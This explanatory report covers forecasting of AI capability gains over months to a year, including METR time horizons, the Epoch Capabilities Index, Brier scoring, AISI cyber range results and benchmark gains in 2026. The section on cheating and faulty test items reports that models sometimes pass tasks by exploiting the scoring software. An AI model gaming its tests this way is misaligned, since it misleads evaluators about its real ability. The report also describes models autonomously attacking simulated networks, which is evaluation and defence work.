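# Forecasting AI capability gains over months and one year

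## What does it mean to forecast AI capabilities a few months or a year ahead?

AI forecasting means making statements about future AI systems that later events can prove right or wrong. Much of the public debate is about distant dates, such as the year when machines will match people at most kinds of work. Short-range forecasts cover what the best systems will be able to do three months or a year from now, and what people, including attackers, will do with them. Security agencies, companies and regulators need these forecasts because they have to commit money and write rules before the systems exist.

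### Capabilities and how testers measure them

A capability is something an AI system can do when a competent user or tester tries to get it to. Performance depends on the model, the harness it runs in, and elicitation. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts, and elicitation is the effort testers put into getting the model to show its full ability. The same model may fail a task with a crude harness and a small budget, then pass it with a better harness and a larger budget.

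A failed test is weaker evidence than a passed one, because a model that fails might pass with a different setup. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, published results for two OpenAI models and said they "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI also thought a better harness, a bigger budget or a human steering the model could improve the results.

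A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that testers use to compare AI systems. It becomes saturated when the best systems score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the gap's standard error (roughly, the size of difference that chance alone would produce). The index is close to 1 when the top five models are indistinguishable and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. A gap half the size of the standard error gives 0.78, and a gap twice its size gives 0.02.

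Of the 60 language benchmarks Akhtar and colleagues examined, 29 scored 0.7 or higher on the index. That probably overstates how many benchmarks the models have mastered, because the index measures only how close the top models' scores are to each other, and those scores can all be low. They call clustering at a low score stagnation, and a new type of model may end it.

Saturation limits how far ahead a benchmark can be used to forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and the human authors checked, notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. A one-year forecast can therefore cover half of a new benchmark's useful life, or a larger share of what remains for an older one.

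### A score, an ability, an effect

A forecast of "AI progress" may be about a benchmark score, an ability in ordinary use, or an effect in the world. Computer hacking has examples of all three, and they diverge widely.

One way to forecast AI capabilities is to predict a benchmark score. In a survey run by AI Digest, 421 people forecast AI developments to the end of 2025, including the best score on Cybench, a benchmark of tasks from professional hacking contests. The best score was 35% when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of the year was 62% and the result was 82%, according to Epoch AI, a research group that helped analyse the survey. The forecasters were well short, but the question was a convenient one because the tasks stay the same, past scores give a trend to extend, and developers publish new scores.

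An 82% score on contest exercises is weaker evidence than one might hope that a model can break into a company. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) says these exercises lack realism, offer limited complexity and represent defensive monitoring poorly. AISI therefore builds its own cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing attack or defence. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one of these ranges from start to finish.

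AISI's harder range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. It has strong security controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI and its partners spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, so a forecaster who had tested only that model would have seen no upward trend to extrapolate.

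Even a cyber range is quite different from ordinary use. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though they still had no login credentials. The simulated company ran everything on its own premises, which few real organisations do today. A year earlier, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) had described AISI's evaluations as "controlled tests, not real-world use".

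The Zero Energy result is still important. Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, Help Net Security reports. He also said the test did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Anyone forecasting ability in ordinary use has to specify whose network is attacked, what defences it has, and how much human help the AI gets.

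The real-world effect is the number of attacks that actually happen. Between 1 September 2025 and 31 August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks, gave support in 337 of those cases and classed 80 as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. These figures cover all attacks, with or without AI, and depend on which victims choose to report. Most successful attacks still relied on familiar weaknesses. Attackers used AI in some incidents, but the NCSC saw no case in which it gave them a new kind of attack, according to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*.

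That is compatible with the Zero Energy result. The NCSC's counting year ended three months before AISI published, and a model that can break into a test network adds nothing to the count until someone obtains it and uses it in a successful attack. The count could also rise without any change in the models, if more criminals used existing tools or more victims came forward.

Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between when an AI capability first exists, when it is deployed in products and workflows, and when it affects society. They observe that AI researchers typically forecast when a capability will exist, while economists forecast economic change. One expert might predict human-level AI by 2030 and another no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both could be correct. The delay between stages varies widely. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades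 after factories first adopted electricity, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch.

### What makes a forecast checkable

A forecast is checkable if a stranger could settle it later without asking the forecaster what they meant. It needs a date, a threshold, a resolution rule (which source will settle the question, and how) and a probability.

Official warnings seldom have all four. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, spoke in November 2026 of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents" in the coming months, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. Nobody could score this forecast, because it leaves open how many months it covers, how large the rise would be and whose count would be used, though it may well be sound advice to a company board. The NCSC's press notice *Cyber chief*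 comes closer because it gives a time limit, forecasting AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. But it doesn't define "AI-powered", so an attack might or might not qualify if the attacker only used a chatbot to edit one email.

A checkable version, with invented numbers, could be: "The NCSC's review of the year to 31 August 2027 will report more than 100 nationally significant incidents; probability 60%." Anyone could settle that in an afternoon, but it is narrower than Horne's warning and leaves out AI. Questions that are easy to settle often differ somewhat from the ones people care about.

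Resolution rules can also become unusable, and the data they rely on can change. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from AI persuasion from medium to high during 2025, but OpenAI then removed persuasion from its risk framework, so the question went unresolved. Epoch AI revised the year's best result on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer-use tasks, from 66.3% to 72.6% after it had published its analysis.

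The median forecast of 62% on Cybench was a predicted score, not a probability, and it did not show how sure the forecasters were. Getting a probability would have required a survey question such as "How likely is a score above 80% by 31 December?"

### Calibration and the Brier score

A single outcome rarely shows whether a probability was a good one, since events with a 30% chance do happen. Judging a forecaster takes many forecasts. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, about 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen.

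The standard tools come from meteorology. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) compared 85 forecasts from the US Weather Bureau with the weather that followed. When the stated chance of rain was 80% or more, it rained only half the time. The forecasts were still informative, since rain was much rarer after low stated chances, but the forecaster needed to adjust his probabilities.

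Calibration alone is too easy to achieve. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella. The score that Brier proposed also rewards telling one day from another. For a yes-or-no question, in the form most people use today, it is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not:

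Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and 1 means complete confidence in the wrong answer every time. (Brier's own version adds up the errors for "yes" and "no" separately, so it runs from 0 to 2.)

Suppose a forecaster gives 90%, 60% and 20% to three events, and only the first two happen. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.04, for an average of 0.07. Answering 50% to everything would score 0.25. If the third event had also happened, its squared error would have been 0.64 and the average 0.27, slightly worse than answering 50% to everything. Three questions are too few to judge a forecaster by, because a single outcome can change the score this much.

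Because the error is squared, a forecaster cannot expect to gain by exaggerating. If she believes that an event has a 70% chance and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 100% instead, it is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. Reporting any probability above or below the one she believes makes her expected score worse.

A Brier score also needs a baseline for comparison. In Brier's worked example, ten rain forecasts score 0.19 on his scale, where lower is better. It rained on three of the ten days, and a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42, so the forecaster showed some skill. In AI forecasting, the natural baseline is a straight-line extrapolation of the recent trend.

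### How growth compounds

Many of the trends that AI forecasters extend grow by multiplication. The usual summary is a doubling time, meaning how long a growing quantity takes to double, and the growth over any period follows from it:

factor = 2^(elapsed time / doubling time)

A quantity that stands at 10 today and doubles every six months grows by a factor of 2^(12/6) = 4 in a year, to 40, and by a factor of 2^(3/6) ≈ 1.4 in three months, to about 14. If the true doubling time is four months, the quantity reaches 80 after a year and about 17 after three months. The same mistake about the doubling time therefore makes the three-month forecast about 16% too low and the one-year forecast 50% too low.

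The formula suits quantities with no ceiling, such as the time horizon, which is the length of task that a system can complete at a stated success rate. It soon fails for percentage scores, which can't exceed 100%. Cybench's starting score of 35% would reach 140% after two doublings. Benchmark scores tend to rise slowly, then steeply, then slowly again near the top, so a forecaster has to guess where on that curve the next year will fall.

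### Why a year

Leading models now replace one another within weeks or months. Sarma and colleagues recount that four developers released major new models between 17 November and 11 December 2025, and that each model briefly took top positions on benchmarks before the next overtook it. The International AI Safety Report, an annual review of the evidence on AI risks, needed two interim updates in 2025 because capabilities had advanced too quickly for yearly publication.

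Cyber defences change more slowly than AI capabilities. ITPro notes that energy companies still depend on old systems that weren't designed to connect to the internet, and that replacing them requires new equipment as well as new software. Cyber Shield, the British government's plan for national automated cyber defence, is a five-year programme, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. Budgets usually run for a year, and new legislation can take longer.

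The models that attackers will use therefore change several times while a defence plan is still in progress. AISI's findings suggest that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading ones by four to six months. On that basis, Haigh expects open models with cyber capabilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. Help Net Security reports that he advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as likely out of date. A forecast for next month would be more accurate than one for next year, but for an organisation setting its 2027 security budget in December 2026, it would cover only the first few weeks of the budget period.

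## How is the pace of AI progress measured?

AI forecasters rely heavily on two measures of progress that have no maximum score. The time horizon, from the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), expresses a model's ability as a length of human working time. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Both depend on test tasks that can run out, contain errors or change.

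### From timed tasks to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon. To measure it, METR starts with a suite of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with clear instructions and a result that software can check. The version it adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours.

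METR measures a task's length by paying skilled professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to complete it as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. If METR has no successful timed attempt, a researcher usually estimates the length. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a post accompanying the paper, reports that the time a task takes humans strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it.

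Each model then attempts every task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% success on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones. The formula that METR (2026) gives in an analysis of its own modelling choices can be rewritten as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. The fitting procedure looks for the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives tasks from large families of similar tasks less weight, so that one topic can't dominate.

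Finally, METR plots each leading model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fits a straight line. On that scale, a straight line means a constant doubling time. For example, METR's January 2026 estimates were 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). The horizon grew by a factor of 61, which is 5.9 doublings in 29 months, or one every 4.9 months. METR calculates its published doubling times from all the leading models in the period, not just two.

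METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and that AI agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. A 12-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can work alone for 12 hours. The people METR tests for comparison are more like new hires than experienced employees, because they start each task without background knowledge of the project.

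A model does not have an even chance of success on every task at its horizon. For example, GPT-5's horizon on the original suite was 2 hours 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

The same curve gives a horizon for any success rate. For 80%, the formula becomes

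80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

On the original suite, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, has a 50% success rate on tasks that are 4 hours 49 minutes long and an 80% success rate on tasks that are 27 minutes long. The gap is wide because the model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. The two figures imply a β of about 0.58, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. Going from an 80% success rate, or odds of 4 to 1, to even odds therefore takes about three and a half doublings, which brings 27 minutes to close to five hours.

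The choice of success rate can also change how large a recent gain looks. When METR published GPT-5's results, the forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that its 80% horizon on the original suite was 25 minutes. Opus 4.5 therefore more than doubled GPT-5's 50% horizon but added only two minutes at 80%. Over longer periods METR finds very similar trends at the two success rates, so this difference may be mostly noise. Still, the 50% figure matters more to someone who can check an AI's work and run it again, while someone who has to trust a single attempt will want the 80% figure or a stricter one. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would take many more very short tasks, and a single broken task could distort the result.

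The 80% figure is also sensitive to models' occasional failures on tasks that should be trivial. The logistic curve can fit these failures only by becoming flatter, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR tested this on Claude Opus 4.6 by counting every task under 15 minutes as a success. Although this change improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to just over 2 hours.

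### The measured series and its doubling times

METR has changed its tasks and calculations several times, so forecasters shouldn't mix figures from different versions. In January 2026 METR expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. The table shows the new estimates for five of them in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets. All the figures predate a correction METR made in March 2026.

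| Model | Original suite (170 tasks) | Expanded suite (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The new estimates mostly fall within the old intervals, but the older models moved down and the newer ones moved up, which makes the trend steeper. The doubling time also depends heavily on where the fitted line starts:

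| Line fitted to models from | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, expanded suite | Growth per year, expanded suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

(METR did not rerun the models from before 2023, so the first line uses their old values in both columns.)

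The long fit averages a slower early period with a faster recent one. The fit from 2024 onwards is more relevant to the next year if growth has sped up, but it uses few models, and METR published no confidence interval for it. The confidence interval for the fit from 2023 onwards is 107 to 161 days on the expanded suite. I trust a range of roughly three to five months more than any one of these doubling times.

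The March 2026 correction removed a term that had made every fitted curve slightly too flat. It lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less, so the doubling times above are probably slightly too short. With the correction, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

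By then the expanded suite was nearly saturated, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026 and included results on much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), relaying reporting by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, which is about 110 days per doubling and falls between January's figures for the fits from 2023 and 2024, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year.

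The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked them to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

Company data suggest a similar gap on everyday work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of real research tasks of two to four hours on their own, which would put the 50% horizon for this work at a few hours, not a week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. The comparison is imperfect because staff choose which tasks to hand over and may choose harder ones as the models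 improve. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to read a METR horizon as a forecast of what an AI system will do in an office.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI deals with a different problem. Because benchmarks saturate and new ones replace them, few models have taken all the same ones. Exam boards face something similar when pupils sit different papers, and they can still put everyone on one scale if the papers have enough pupils in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the same idea to AI with this formula:

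score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise as ability passes that difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. C, D and α can't be observed directly, so the researchers estimated them together by searching for the values that brought the predicted scores closest to 1,324 actual scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

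The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty, for example, leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. GPT-4 then has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 of 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2.5 and slope 3, it would predict 6% and 61%. The same difference in ability adds 10 percentage points on the easy benchmark and 55 on the hard one, so a single benchmark is a poor guide to the pace of progress.

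The ability of the leading models rises in roughly a straight line over time, even though the fit does not use release dates. Ho and colleagues estimate the rate at 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

The published ECI uses the same method with rescaled numbers. Epoch AI puts the rate at 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The two rates cover different periods, so the difference between them is weak evidence of acceleration.

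A constant gain in ECI points is compatible with exponential growth in the time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that ability on their scale predicts the logarithm of METR's horizon well (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit):

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

For GPT-5, the formula gives a time horizon of 181 minutes, which is between METR's January estimates of 138 minutes on the original task suite and 214 on the expanded one. A gain of 0.55 units in a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6, which implies a doubling time of about four months. The agreement with METR's estimates is reassuring but not independent confirmation, because the researchers fitted the formula to METR's data, and any two quantities that rise steadily over the same years will tend to correlate.

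A single score also doesn't show which skills a model is relatively strong or weak in. Claude models do better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems, and several do worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tend to show the opposite pattern. A forecast of the ECI is therefore only a rough guide to any one skill, including hacking.

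The measured pace also depends on which models are included in the index. An 11-week METR study of Anthropic's internal data, reported in November 2026, found that Anthropic had gained ECI points about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The data included three internal models better than any public model, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could also be read as showing that Mythos was a one-off jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. Outside forecasters usually have only the public models. They also can't fully check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

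### Too few long tasks

Time horizons are least certain for the newest models, which matter most to a one-year forecast. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and others that it usually fails, and it keeps running short of tasks that new models fail. When it increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper bound for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

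Shorter tasks were scarce too. *How to game the METR plot* reports that only 14 tasks were one to four hours long, the range where the leading models of 2025 stood, and that a developer could train towards them, even by accident, because their topics are public. In a comment collected in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, an author of the original paper says that the team made as few tasks as it could while still getting acceptable error bars.

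A handful of tasks can change a result substantially. Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes when the roughly 15% of tasks that are public are excluded, mostly because they include five machine-learning tasks on which it did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop reflects the noise in a small sample. Lee reports that David Rein, a METR researcher, has publicly urged readers to take the warnings about noise literally.

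The measures of how long tasks take humans are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Because of this noise, the tasks that appear longest are probably shorter than measured. One rough adjustment lowers the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

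Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, so the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. His criticism is stronger against the length of the horizons than against their growth rate. If METR's testers took twice as long as they should have on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be unaffected. If the overestimates were proportionally larger for long tasks, recent growth would look too fast.

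The growth is much larger than these errors. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) says that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, though one of its main authors warns there that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. The data clearly show that horizons have grown fast over several years, but they are much weaker evidence that one model is ahead of another or that growth sped up in a particular quarter.

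### Cheating and faulty test items

Models sometimes pass a test by exploiting the scoring software instead of doing the task. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, which several people then review to settle the final scores. Suppose a model attempts a task six times, solving it honestly three times, cheating twice and failing once. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 83% if it counts as success, and 75% if the tester discards the cheating runs. The measured horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR counted cheating.

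More than one of these rules is defensible. A cheating run doesn't show whether the model can do the task, and a model that finds a flaw in a scoring program has shown some skill at finding flaws. A forecast question about a time horizon should therefore state which rule applies.

Errors in a test also distort scores. Both SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, have turned out to contain faulty items. If a benchmark marks correct answers wrong on a tenth of its items, a perfect model will score 90%, and progress will seem to stop there. When the benchmark's owners fix those items, scores jump even though the models haven't changed. A forecaster who extrapolated the old scores could miss both the plateau and the jump.

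Combining many benchmarks, as the ECI does, reduces the effect of any one faulty test. Ho and colleagues found that the combined score predicted METR's horizons well, while SWE-bench Verified scores alone predicted them worse than guessing the average would have.

### What a change of version does to a trend

Costa (2026), in the preprint *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public evidence available up to 12 August 2026 on 62 AI systems he selected, 27 closed and 35 open-weight. He wanted to relate the computing power used in training to capability, but only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a METR 50% horizon. Compute estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all those released in 2026. None of the open-weight systems had a METR horizon.

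The last of these findings partly reflects Costa's choice of data. He used horizons from METR's expanded suite, but METR's log of updates shows it had also measured several open-weight models in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The missing compute estimates are a more serious problem, because forecasters have little recent public data for predicting next year's models from planned spending on computing power.

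Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his record (73.2%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. These results share tasks, testers and statistical methods, so a mistake in any of these could affect all 52, as the fitting error that METR corrected in March 2026 did. The percentage describes only Costa's sample, but it means many forecasts that seem independent may rest on the same measurements.

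Costa examined how the change of suite affects measured horizons by comparing seven models that METR had measured on both the original and the expanded suite. If the new suite had multiplied every horizon by the same factor, a line fitted to the logarithms of the new values against those of the old would have a slope of 1. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390. A doubling on the original suite therefore corresponds to growth by a factor of about 2.3 on the expanded one.

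That accounts for most of the apparent acceleration between METR's two versions. Dividing the original suite's 165-day doubling time by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to the 131 days METR obtained on the expanded suite. (An exact match would be surprising, since Costa took his figures after the March correction.) Anyone who combined old values for early models with new values for recent ones could mistake part of this change in the test for faster AI progress.

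Seven models are too few to measure the distortion precisely, and Costa's method does not account for error in the old horizons. He estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 31 models measured on both versions.

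## How much do AI assistants gain in a few months?

The best AI systems went from near zero to near perfect on some benchmarks in 2026, but on others a new release gained only a few points. People who use AI at work have gained too, though more slowly than the most striking benchmark scores have risen. Their gains seem to depend on practice with the tools and on how fast colleagues can check the results.

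### Score gains between releases

ARC-AGI-3, from the nonprofit ARC Prize, is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and their score depends on how few actions that takes. People can solve every game. When ARC Prize published the benchmark in March 2026, its paper reported a top model score of 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, scored 7.8%, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at about 30% later that month. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September.

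In March, every model scored below 1%, so forecasters had no trend to extend. Experts also underestimated one kind of progress. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected AI systems to keep needing far more actions than people, even in games they could solve. Less than six months later, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels in the more favourable of two test set-ups.

FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath problem set, took longer. According to the technology site QbitAI, the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. OpenAI reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra. The two scores are not quite comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in June 2026 and Tier 4 went from 50 problems to 43. The corrections affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly,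 a score of 5% on the whole tier would mean only about 9% on the sound problems, so the corrections explain very little of the gain.

| Benchmark | Earlier score | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (novel games) | 0.5% (best model, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 5–6 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 (novel games) | 7.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 8 weeks |
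| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | about 5% (best model, July 2025) | 98% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 14 months |
| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 56.3% (Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026) | 69.9% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) | 10 weeks |
| RoboDojo (simulated robot control) | 27.6% (Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026) | 64.9% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) | 10 weeks |

The last two rows come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. They compare the same two models over the same ten weeks, but the gain is 14 points on one benchmark and 37 on the other. On FrontierCode 2.0, another programming benchmark, Fable 5.2 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, then seven weeks old, by only 3.6 points. These figures are Anthropic's own, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 ahead of potential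 IPO*. Gains vary so much between benchmarks that a forecast of how much models will gain by spring needs to specify the benchmark.

Some gains are mainly reductions in cost. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. Playtech's *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, it did so at less than a third of the cost. The gain would look modest to someone forecasting the top score, but the saving would be large for a company paying for thousands of tasks a day.

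The other big developers released models at a similar pace. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists three Google models (Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) released between 10 and 18 November, and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, released on 16 November.

### What coding and computer-use assistants became able to do

Coding assistants can now work on one project for days or weeks. In June 2026 Epoch AI and METR launched MirrorCode, a benchmark that tests whether models can rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. Models may work on their own for weeks at a time, and by early July the best had scored 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

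In November, an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design an operating system from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself as subagents, and after eight days it had a system that starts up on a laptop, with its own disk, keyboard and network drivers and a login screen. Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched* reports that Fable 5.2 also helped Anthropic move a critical production service to another programming language, after which the service started about 26 times faster.

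These demonstrations show that the model has done such things at least once. To calculate a success rate, we would need to know how many similar projects failed, and a company launching a product has little reason to publish its failures. MirrorCode is less spectacular but better evidence, because its designers chose the tasks in advance.

Computer-use assistants operate ordinary software as a person would, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, but this score is not comparable with the 2025 results, which came from an older version of the test. On 26 October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, which it advertises for fast computer use at scale.

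New abilities also reach cheaper models quickly. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June, it claimed that the model could plan, browse and work on its own at a level that had required larger and more expensive models "just a few months ago" (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026)). OpenAI released two cheaper models 19 days after GPT-6 Astra and said it had trained them with similar methods (OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*). A forecast of what an ordinary subscriber will be able to do in six months can therefore rely largely on what the most expensive model does today.

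### How often the lead changes hands

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times, and the median stay at the top has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. OpenAI's o1 had the longest stay since GPT-4's, at just over three months.

The leads are often tiny. Claude Fable 5 ranked first with a score of 161, against 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro, according to ProPakistani. At Epoch's estimated rate of 14 points a year, one point is about four weeks of ordinary progress, and small errors in the index could reverse the order. A developer's next release may also overtake its own model. In September, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 beat Fable 5.1 on several important benchmarks within weeks of Fable 5.1's launch, at a 60% lower price (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases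 Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*).

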